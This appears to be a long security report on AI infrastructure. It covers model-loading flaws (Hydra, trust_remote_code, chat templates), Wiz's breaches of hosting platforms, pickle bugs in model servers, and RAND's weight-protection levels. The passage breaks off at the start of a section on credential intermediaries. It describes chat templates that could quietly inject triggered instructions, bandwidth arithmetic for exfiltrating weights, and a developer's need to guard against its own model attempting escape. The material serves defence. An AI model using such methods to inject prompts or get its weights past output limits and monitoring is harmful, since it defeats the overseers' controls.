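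Hydra released its denylist in version 1.3.4. Hydra's documentation warns that the denylist is not a complete security boundary and that people should use "instantiate" only with configuration they trust. Red Hat's *Bug 2521165 (CVE-2026-68508)* (August 2026) therefore overstates the protection when it describes that version as fixing the flaw.

Hydra 1.4, still a release candidate in late November 2026, adds an allowlist that checks both the name and the function behind it. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* explains that this list must come from trusted Python code and never from the configuration, because a configuration file that could set the list could approve its own choices. Programs without a list will still run under version 1.4, with a warning and the old denylist. Version 1.5 will require developers to supply a list or explicitly switch off the checks.

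An allowlist limits which functions the configuration can call, but not what those functions do. If a developer approves a function that starts other programs, the configuration can use it to start any program. Hydra's developers therefore recommend approving functions that can do only what the configuration needs, which applies least privilege to the functions themselves.

### How many models the flaws affected

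Unit 42 counted over 700 models in NeMo's format on Hugging Face in January 2026, including some of the site's most popular. Salesforce's Uni2TS models had hundreds of thousands of downloads, and FlexTok's had tens of thousands. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Using Hydra does not by itself make a library vulnerable, because a model's author has no control over the settings if the library passes only its own to Hydra.

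As of December 2025, Unit 42 knew of no attack that used these flaws, but few people would have noticed one. Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe, and did not make their metadata easy to inspect. An attacker would have needed only to publish a modified copy of a popular model, as many legitimate users do every day.

### The trust_remote_code option

Some repositories include Python code for the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading and running models, runs this code only if the user changes trust_remote_code from its default of False to True. The code then runs with all of the user's permissions, so a user who wants one new kind of layer also gives the code's author access to every file and credential on the account. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* analysed about 600 online discussions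 and found that many users mistakenly thought the option only allowed the library to load metadata.

A safe default doesn't protect users if other software overrides it. In *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, Cherny (2026) reports that NeMo had set the option to True inside several of its functions for importing models, so those functions ran a repository's code without prompting the user. This flaw was separate from the one in NeMo's use of Hydra, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026) lists versions before 2.6.1 as affected by it.

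In two other cases, a configuration file bypassed the trust_remote_code setting within Transformers itself. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. When Transformers read a configuration file, it copied every field into its own settings, including internal ones that model authors were not supposed to control. One internal setting could name a repository of code for speeding up the model's calculations, and the library would download and run that code even with trust_remote_code set to False. The developers had protected the public version of this setting but not the internal one.

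The configuration contained only plain text, so restricting a file to simple values is not enough if the program later uses one of those values as the name of code to run. The program also needs an allowlist of the fields it will accept.

Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw in March 2026. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the preceding six months. The attack also required an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in that time, so that figure is a better guide to how many machines were at risk. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

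The second case involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a LightGlue configuration file could override the user's choice of False in Transformers 5.2.0. In effect, whoever wrote the file could approve its code, which Hydra's developers want to prevent by keeping the allowlist out of the configuration.

Transformers also used to run some local code without the user's permission. Some repositories include their own code for generating text, and the library ran it automatically if the repository was already in a folder on the user's machine, even though downloading a stranger's code does not make it safer. A code change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* makes that option necessary for local folders too.

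### Chat templates

Most chat models come with another small program, the chat template, which arranges the system's instructions and the conversation into the single text that the model reads. Models expect different layouts, so each model's author supplies a template, written in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions.

Transformers runs these templates without requiring trust_remote_code, but only inside Jinja's sandbox, which blocks access to the rest of Python. The llama-cpp-python library, which runs GGUF models, at first used Jinja without the sandbox. A template inside a GGUF file could therefore run commands on the user's machine, even though GGUF is a data-based format. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in 2024 by running templates in the sandbox.

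The sandbox protects the computer, but the template still controls all the text the model receives. A malicious template could add instructions to every request, or only to requests that contain a certain phrase, and the application code would not detect them unless it inspected the finished text. A team can avoid this by reviewing the template and keeping its own fixed copy in the application code.

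### What a fixed list costs researchers

Researchers who design new kinds of model have a reasonable objection to this. *An Empirical Study* explains that a new way of encoding word positions, for example, needs code that no configuration file can describe. If researchers could not share that code with the weights, every user would have to rewrite it or wait until a library such as Transformers included the new design. Developers in the study often asked for this kind of library support, and some copied repositories and edited the files by hand to avoid switching on trust_remote_code.

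Most models would lose nothing because they don't use custom code. The study found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%). That figure somewhat understates the need for custom code, because a large share of repositories are variations on a few well-known models, and custom code tends to come with the new designs that others then copy. DeepSeek-R1, one of the most influential open models of 2025, came with its own configuration code.

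NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok used "instantiate" to create their own classes, so restricting it to an allowlist of those classes removed almost nothing that the projects used. Researchers who write a new class can add it to Hydra's allowlist with one more line of code. They can no longer send someone a configuration file that runs the new class on a machine whose owner has not approved it.

Strict rules also block some harmless requests. Hydra's *Restricted targets* describes one such refusal as "intentional collateral damage" of keeping the rule simple. The greater danger is that library developers get tired of the refusals and switch the protection off for everyone, as Flair's developers did with PyTorch's restricted loader and NeMo's did with trust_remote_code. Hydra's switch for this disables the denylist as well as the allowlist, so a project that uses it ends up with less protection than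 it had before.

When a model needs its own code, a user can at least read one version and set the library to load only that version. Otherwise the author, or someone who has stolen the author's account, can change the code after the user has decided to trust it. Cherny also recommends loading models in a sandbox, away from any system that holds production credentials. Users have to set this up themselves, because none of the five model-sharing platforms in *An Empirical Study* fully sandboxes custom code while a model loads.

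## Platforms that run models uploaded by strangers: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core

Model-hosting platforms run code uploaded by strangers, usually on machines that many customers share. In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz published tests of three of them: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. On each platform, they started with an ordinary customer's access and reached a part of the system that also served other customers.

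All three platforms used Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster, which is a group of machines called nodes. The programs run in containers, which have their own view of files and the network but share the node's kernel, the core of its operating system. Containers that work closely together form a pod.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try a model on the company's servers. Wiz altered the language model GPT-2 to run Wiz's code when loaded, and uploaded it as a private pickle model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them.

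The model needed only its weights and the user's input, but its pod could also contact Amazon's metadata service, which gives each machine in Amazon's cloud the credentials for its own identity. Wiz used the node's credentials to request a token for the cluster. The request had to include the cluster's name, which the researchers could not guess. They found it in a label on an Amazon machine, because the node also had permission to look up details of those machines. With the token, Wiz could list every pod in the cluster and obtain secrets for moving further into it.

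Wiz's two accounts differ on what it accessed. In a short summary, Wiz reports that it accessed other customers' models and datasets. In the full account, it demonstrates access to the secrets but says only that an attacker could have reached the customers' data.

Hugging Face Spaces hosts small applications in containers, which it builds from a recipe the customer supplies. Wiz found the finished container well isolated, but the recipe can also run commands during the build, and the build machine had access to an internal registry that stored finished containers for many customers. Any build could download or overwrite all of them, so an attacker could have replaced other customers' applications.

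Wiz recommended limiting how many network hops a metadata reply can travel, so that it reaches the node but not the pods on it. For the registry, it recommended requiring a login and restricting access. Hugging Face reported that it had resolved all the issues and had separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. The company considered banning pickle but kept allowing it, with scans and warnings, because many people still used it. A ban would have blocked Wiz's way into the Inference API but would not have protected Spaces, which is designed to run customers' code.

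### Replicate

Replicate's customers upload a container with both a model and the code to run it, so Wiz could run code there without a pickle file. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers had administrator rights inside their container, but their pod had no Kubernetes account and could not contact the cluster's control service. This blocked the kind of attack that had worked at Hugging Face.

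The pod also held a second container running a process called "director", which passed instructions to the model and communicated with the rest of Replicate. The two containers shared a network connection, so Wiz could watch director's unencrypted traffic to a database that held a queue of many customers' requests. Wiz didn't have the password needed to open a new connection to the database, but director had already signed in, so the researchers inserted their own commands into its open connection.

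Each entry in the queue included the customer's input and could include a web address to notify about the result. Wiz changed this address in a request made from another of its own accounts, then received the input and output and showed that it could alter the output. This makes Replicate's service a confused deputy. The service itself sent the data to the new address, so blocking outgoing traffic from the model's container would not have prevented the attack.

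*Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, written for Replicate by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, explains that the attack needed both raw access to the shared network and unencrypted traffic. Replicate already knew that it should encrypt the traffic, but it overlooked the shared network and thought that the isolation between containers gave it more time. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after Wiz advised it to do so, Replicate removed the two network privileges from all model containers. It has encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

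These repairs blocked one path to the queue but left the queue shared. The slides for *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a later Wiz talk at Black Hat (2025), describe a different path to a central Replicate database. The researchers used a flaw in container software to escape onto the node, where they found the database password. Under the principle of least common mechanism, a password on one node should give access only to the requests assigned to that node.

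### SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models on data they keep elsewhere, so it stores credentials for their other cloud accounts. Customers can run any code in their training jobs. SAP restricted each job's network access with a proxy in a neighbouring container and used a separate check to block dangerous settings, such as running as administrator.

Wiz's *SAPwned* describes two settings that the check did not block. One let a job see inside the proxy's container and read the proxy's access token. The other let a job choose the user ID it ran under. Wiz chose the proxy's ID, which was exempt from the traffic rules, so the job could contact the whole internal network.

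Several services on that network required no login:

- Six file stores held customers' code and training data, in folders sorted by customer.
- A logging service disclosed its own Amazon keys, which opened a store of logs.
- An installation service disclosed passwords for reading and changing SAP's internal containers. It also accepted new software from anyone, including software with administrator rights over the cluster.

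Wiz used those administrator rights to read the credentials its own account had stored for Amazon and other services. It could have read other customers' credentials the same way.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first on 16 February. Twelve days later Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws, and SAP finished repairing everything on 15 May. Wiz concluded that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. SAP had checked traffic once, at the proxy, and trusted whatever got past it, which violates the principle of complete mediation.

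### Flaws copied between model servers

Attackers don't need to upload a model if they can reach a flaw in the model server. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes a flaw that spread through several popular servers because developers copied each other's code.

A large model often runs as several processes that exchange messages. Many servers send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version includes a convenience function that unpickles whatever it receives. In 2024, Oligo found this function in Meta's Llama Stack on a connection that required no login, so anyone who could send it a message could run code. Oligo then found nearly the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

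Meta and Modular switched to formats that hold only data, so messages can no longer run code. NVIDIA made the receiver check that each message came from someone with a secret key, which limits who can send a harmful message. vLLM replaced the affected engine with a safe one. SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Only some clearly belonged to working model servers, so the count doesn't show how many systems an attacker could have taken over.

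SGLang had more such flaws in 2026. In March, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, described two parts of the server that unpickled messages without requiring a login. SGLang fixed both in version 0.5.10. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described a third part that did the same and accepted connections from any network by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) added a fourth in July. By then the developers had begun moving to a data-only format, but pickle was still the default. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), a separate flaw lets remote attackers run Python code in versions 0.5.10, the release that fixed the March flaws, to 0.5.22.

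Other projects had made the same mistake. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes it in KTransformers, another server for language models. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports it in LMCache, which stores earlier computations so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. By default, LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine, but the project's Kubernetes example opens it to every network. Its official containers also run it as administrator. No fix existed when the security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October.

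A server can still be attacked after pickle is removed. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, describes a memory error that could let an outsider run code without involving pickle. The error was in an optional part of llama.cpp that spreads a model across machines. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an attack on vLLM through a damaged image, which anyone allowed to send pictures to the model could submit. vLLM version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

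NVIDIA's Triton, a server for many kinds of model, had a flaw in every version before r26.03 that let attackers bypass its login check by using another route into the server, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026). Teams that installed r26.03 soon had to update again, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) lists further flaws in versions up to 26.06. Because new flaws appear this often, operators have to plan for an attacker taking control of the model server.

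### A contained model server

*Baseline Security Controls*, from the US research institute RAND, recommends giving each application its own token with minimal rights, dividing the network into segments and limiting which internal services a language model can contact. These are general goals, and the platform cases and server flaws suggest how to apply them to a model server, which only needs to read one set of weights, accept inputs and return outputs.

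The process that serves the model should be able to read the weights and its own program files, but write only to a small temporary folder that the system empties at each restart. One of the SGLang flaws from May let outsiders write files anywhere the server could write. With read-only storage, they could not have replaced the model or planted code to run at the next restart. They could still have copied the weights, which matters more to companies that keep their models secret.

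The server also needs no cloud credentials. A separate program can use its own credentials to fetch the weights, then exit before the server starts. The operator must also block the metadata service, or code in the pod can request new credentials from it, as Wiz did at Hugging Face. Replicate kept its credentials out of the model's container, but the program that held them shared a network with the model, so programs with credentials belong in a different pod.

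Each customer's server should have a separate identity with no rights over the cluster. At Hugging Face, an uploaded model could be used to take on the node's identity. At Replicate, the model had no Kubernetes identity, so Wiz had to find a harder route. SAP's case shows that the platform, not the customer, should choose the user ID a job runs under. Servers also shouldn't run as administrator, which LMCache's server does in its official containers.

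Outgoing connections should be blocked by default, with an allowlist for the few that the server needs. This would have stopped Wiz's job at SAP from exploring the internal network, if the job could not change the block. SAP's proxy ran next to the customer's code and exempted traffic from its own user ID. A firewall on the node or in the network would not have had this weakness. Blocking connections also limits the harm from flaws in the code that loads models. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes two vLLM files that allowed a repository's own code to run even when the operator had forbidden it. A server that cannot contact the repository cannot download that code, although it could still run a copy stored beside the weights.

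Users need one narrow interface that takes an input and returns an output. Functions for changing weights, loading add-ons or inspecting the server belong on a separate connection that only operators can reach, or should be off. Messages between the server's own processes need a login and a data-only format. In late July 2026, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, which had no patches at the time. The measures above apply to them as follows:

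| SGLang flaw | Measure that would limit it |
|---|---|
| Loading an add-on unpickles data, and its denylist is incomplete | Turn the function off for users |
| An optional debugging feature lets requests run code | Leave the feature off |
| A request can give an image address that leads to internal services or local files | Block outgoing connections; keep secrets off the disk |
| Loading new weights can fall back to unrestricted pickle | Turn the function off; accept only safetensors |
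| A status page can reveal the server's keys | Hide the page from users |
| Two functions let outsiders copy all the weights | Turn both off; block outgoing connections |

The image attack on vLLM used the normal interface for sending pictures, so a narrow interface would not have stopped it. Operators whose service only handles text can turn off image input. Others have to rely on installing updates promptly and on the limits around the server.

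Building and serving need separate accounts. The build account should be able to store containers for only one customer, and the serving account should be able to read them but not change them. The build machine for Hugging Face Spaces could overwrite every customer's container. At SAP, the installation service held passwords that gave access to read and change containers, so anyone who obtained those passwords could have tampered with software that SAP would later run.

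### The cost of separating customers

All these limits apply within a container, but customers' containers still share a kernel. A flaw in the kernel or the container software can let an attacker take over the whole node, as in Wiz's second attack on Replicate. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it must still break through the software that separates the virtual machines. Platforms that run strangers' code have good reason to add this barrier.

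A virtual machine doesn't protect services that customers share outside it. Microsoft's Azure Container Instances gave each customer's pod its own virtual machine, but these machines were nodes in a shared Kubernetes cluster, and Unit 42 found a way for a malicious customer to attack others. Virtual machines would not have protected Hugging Face's registry either, because the build process had permission to overwrite it.

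Separate servers also waste accelerators, the expensive chips that run models. Suppose ten customers each need an accelerator for six minutes an hour. If their requests never overlap, one accelerator can serve them all. If each customer has a separate one, the platform needs ten, and each is idle 90% of the time. The platform could shut down idle servers, but then customers have to wait for a restart. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and reading it from a disk at two gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds in either a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine must also start its own operating system and reserve memory for it. Containers avoid that extra step, but for large models much of the delay comes from reloading the weights.

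Platforms can reduce this cost by separating customers only where the risk is high. Customers who use the same public model can share one server if the platform supplies all the code, because none of them can upload a program to it. Customers who bring their own code would each get a virtual machine and pay for its idle time. Sharing still carries some risk, since one user's damaged image could have compromised a vLLM server that was answering everyone else. Shared caches may be another weak point. The Hacker News mentions a GitHub user's reports that outsiders could read different customers' cached data without logging in, which LMCache's developers had not confirmed.

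## Keeping frontier model weights apart from the products that use them

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have to protect the weights because attackers want them. They try to design their systems so that a chatbot or a customer's application can send the model questions and receive answers but cannot read the weights.

### Why developers guard the weights

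*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) makes the case for this separation. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and its weights hold the result of that spending. To use stolen weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run it, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. A company cannot recall a copied model the way it can cancel a stolen password. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently.

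Weights are also easier to isolate than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, and many engineers need to know it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model need only its outputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that isolation does not work the same way for the techniques that make models better. Those are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

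### How a product queries a model it cannot read

When someone types a question into a product, the application sends the text to the developer's interface with a credential that permits queries. The interface checks the credential and passes the text to a model server on a separate network, which returns only the answer. The application can therefore query the model but cannot read its weights, and an attacker who takes over the application gains only the same access to the model. The model server needs the same containment as one on a hosting platform.

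Many employees also work with the weights directly, and most of RAND's advice concerns these employees. RAND recommends storing the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, where researchers cannot freely make copies. One forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine would make the defences around the others pointless. The machines that store weights should not run any less secure software, and the code that accesses the weights should be simple and use as little outside software as possible.

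Removing the download function is not enough to make an interface safe. A function that returns a single weight by its position looks harmless, but a program can call it until it has them all. Researchers often want to run a model with a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) of their own choosing. RAND warns that an engineer could easily use that freedom to extract the weights. It suggests three designs that avoid these problems:

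| Design | What authorised users can do | What keeps the weights inside |
|---|---|---|
| Certified functions | Send text and receive text; trusted researchers can also train the model through two narrow functions | The security team has checked that each function is hard to abuse |
| Limited output | Run any code next to the weights | Total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year |
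| Isolated room | Run any code and view any result | The computers have no outside connection, and no electronic devices enter or leave |

RAND proposes letting up to 100 people use the limited-output design, up to 50 use the isolated room, and up to 20 copy the weights. None of them would have permanent access. At least two people would have to approve a change to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new copy of the full weights. This separation of privilege would prevent an attacker who steals one employee's account from taking the model.

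### RAND's five security levels

These rules belong to the third of RAND's five security levels. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, restricted access, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage only on servers, hardware keys for signing in, checks for stray copies |
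| SL3 | Criminal groups and the company's own employees | Few central copies, hardened interfaces, caps on the number of people with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, output limits built into the hardware, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that runs the model but cannot output its weights |

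RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It based the levels on the judgement of 32 experts it interviewed, not on tests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The encryption listed under SL4 is called confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a server has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. In RAND's design, this environment creates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that auditors have approved and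 signed. That code decrypts the weights and outputs only the answer it computes.

An administrator who took over such a machine would find only encrypted weights. The signed code is still trusted code in Bernstein's sense, because a bug that made it output the weights would defeat the encryption. RAND noted that in mid-2024, confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks and was not ready for production. Its experts still agreed overwhelmingly that developers should adopt it next.

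### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Because model weights are large, limiting the rate of outbound data makes them slow to steal. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The limit only delays the theft, so it helps if the developer notices before the copy is complete.

A thief may not need to copy the whole terabyte. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND points out that models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, which reduces the file to 250 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of several partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

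| Outbound limit | All weights, 1 terabyte | All weights at 4 bits, 250 gigabytes | A quarter of those, 62.5 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |

RAND therefore recommends assuming that the weights are at most a tenth of their actual size. The last row is RAND's example limit for a research server, which works out to about 890 bits per second, although RAND gives the figure as about 100.

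Any limit on outbound bandwidth must leave enough for legitimate traffic. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so an answer sent at 100 tokens per second uses 3,200 bits per second, and a 1-megabit connection can carry about 300 such answers at once. A service that answers 100,000 people at once at that speed needs 320 megabits per second. A thief who could disguise weights as answers and use all of that capacity could take a terabyte in about seven hours. Images and video need far more capacity than text.

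For SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected installation each year should total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 400 tokens per second, enough for four simultaneous answers at 100 tokens per second each. Compressing the text would allow several times as many tokens, but a busy commercial server would still exceed the limit. Adding installations would serve more users, but a thief who controlled 20 of them could take a different 5% of the weights from each and have the whole model within a year.

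RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were very useful and put almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and severely disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that which side is right depends on the machine. A research server that returns a few charts and averages can work under a very tight limit, but a public chatbot cannot.

Even for research, output allowances add up across accounts. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte of weights, but all 50 accounts together could take it in 20 months, or in five months if the weights were compressed to 4 bits each. Both rates are far above the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example for the same design, so a developer would have to cap the total output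 as well as each researcher's share.

### What developers report doing

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, known as ASL-3, that it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Employees' devices run only approved software. Changes to the code that protects the weights need a cryptographic signature, and some need extra reviewers.

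Anthropic called its outbound limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until an attacker already inside its systems would struggle to take the weights unnoticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect attacks.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten controls. Some make stolen credentials less useful. Privileged cloud accounts require a new sign-in every hour, and sensitive systems reject even a valid credential if the request comes from an unapproved network. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the protected area. Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and its ASL-3 rules require such partners to have equivalent protections.

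Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3. SL3 should stop disgruntled employees, including those who work with the weights. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Two-person approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim it can stop them. ASL-3 also excludes state hackers who target the company specifically.

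That was still the position in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the company's next report. Anthropic believed no frontier developer could reliably stop such states. It also expected theft to become more tempting, because developers were making it harder to misuse or copy models in other ways. The published version of Anthropic's report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the protection is.

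Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that since April the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because so many autonomous agents were working inside the company. A developer now has to consider escape attempts by its own model as well as intrusions by outsiders.

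OpenAI has described similar measures in less detail. In 2024 it reported that access to the storage holding its research models' weights required more than one person's approval, and that its research network could contact only approved internet addresses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. Its February 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry and do not show which level Google has reached.

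There is little independent evidence. Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's early ASL-3 design and suggested improvements, and the company holds several standard security certificates. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, because companies do not publish their level.

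Anthropic also set itself the goal of launching "moonshot" research projects on much stronger security. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company does not treat such goals as hard commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it had launched the projects.

### Official rules

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries published non-binding guidance on AI security for organisations that run models developed by someone else. It advises these organisations to harden the interfaces to the weights, return only the data that a task needs, and store the weights in isolation, for example in a separate enclave.

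The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force because developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing is voluntary. For the most capable models, signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location where they store weights, and to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They also agree to authorise only the people and software that need access, and to check those permissions at least every six months. They must harden the interfaces to the weights, for instance by limiting output, and reduce the number of people who can bypass those interfaces. The Code calls for confidential computing only where appropriate.

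These demands resemble RAND's SL3 but lack its numerical limits. The Code doesn't cap how many people can access the weights or how much data can leave, so two companies could both comply while providing very different levels of protection. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. RAND likewise sees no point in guarding particular copies of weights that are already public.

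### What a breached product still exposes

If an attacker takes over an application that queries a model, keeping the model's weights elsewhere does not protect the chat histories, documents and account tokens that the application handles.

| What the attacker controls | Weights | Users' data | Ability to query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's account | Protected | That user's | Yes, within the account's limits |
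| The application | Protected | Everything the application can read | Yes, until someone cancels its credential |
| The model server | At risk, unless encryption during use and output limits hold | Every question and answer that passes through | Yes |

A few people working for Anthropic's data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key for querying Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after this way in had been open for several weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the contractors did not reach any weights or customer data, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

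Keeping the weights separate let Anthropic end the misuse by closing off access, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights. But the contractors still used a powerful model for weeks without permission. A key valid only for the models their work required would have prevented them from using Mythos Preview.

Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without touching its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would total about 400 megabytes, less than a tenth of the 1% annual limit for a one-terabyte model. Outbound limits therefore cannot detect distillation, and developers have to look for suspicious patterns in the queries. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) listed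 distillation as one of seven kinds of harmful activity it had disrupted, and one of the cases involved its most powerful class of models.

### The cost to researchers

Researchers who work on the models complain that tight access slows them down. RAND acknowledges that all three of its designs rule out popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings), because that software gives users the full weights. Common machine learning platforms would probably also fail the SL4 software review because they depend on so many other packages.

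The output limits particularly hinder interpretability research. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Exporting them all takes two megabytes per token, so a monthly allowance of one gigabyte covers 500 tokens, or about a page of text. Researchers can avoid this by sending their analysis code to the protected server and taking out only the results, but then they have to decide in advance what to measure and send more code to follow up each unexpected result. They can explore freely in the isolated room, but only if they can travel to it and work without their usual devices.

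RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict between security and research access, because researchers who can run experiments through a restricted interface have less need to read the weights.

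Anthropic's experience suggests that how much security measures slow other work depends partly on their timing. In 2025 it reported that its new code reviews had not slowed its engineers much, partly because Claude helped with routine checks. In the spring of 2026, when it tightened security quickly across the company, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Some researchers left model training for safeguards and security, and the effort took priority over research where necessary. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

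Competition makes companies reluctant to accept such delays. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development, and a group called the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn RAND's highest security level into a standard that companies could adopt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protection for research secrets to require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication, some of which could take years to prepare.

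## Intermediaries that hold many credentials: Salesloft Drift and LiteLLM

An application that queries a model on someone else's servers needs a key, so a company with many applications ends up with keys in many places. It can move them into an intermediary, a program that holds the keys and makes requests for all the applications. This removes many direct connections, but it also removes boundaries that limited risk, because every user's requests now pass through one program that holds all the keys. That goes against the principle of least common mechanism. Attackers exploited this kind of concentrated access at Salesloft in 2025 and at LiteLLM in 2026.

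### Drift's tokens for Salesforce

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, owns Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift connects to a company's other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. It connects through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another without learning the user's password. After the company approves the connection once, Drift receives an access token, which opens the account, and a refresh token, which obtains a new access token when the old one expires.

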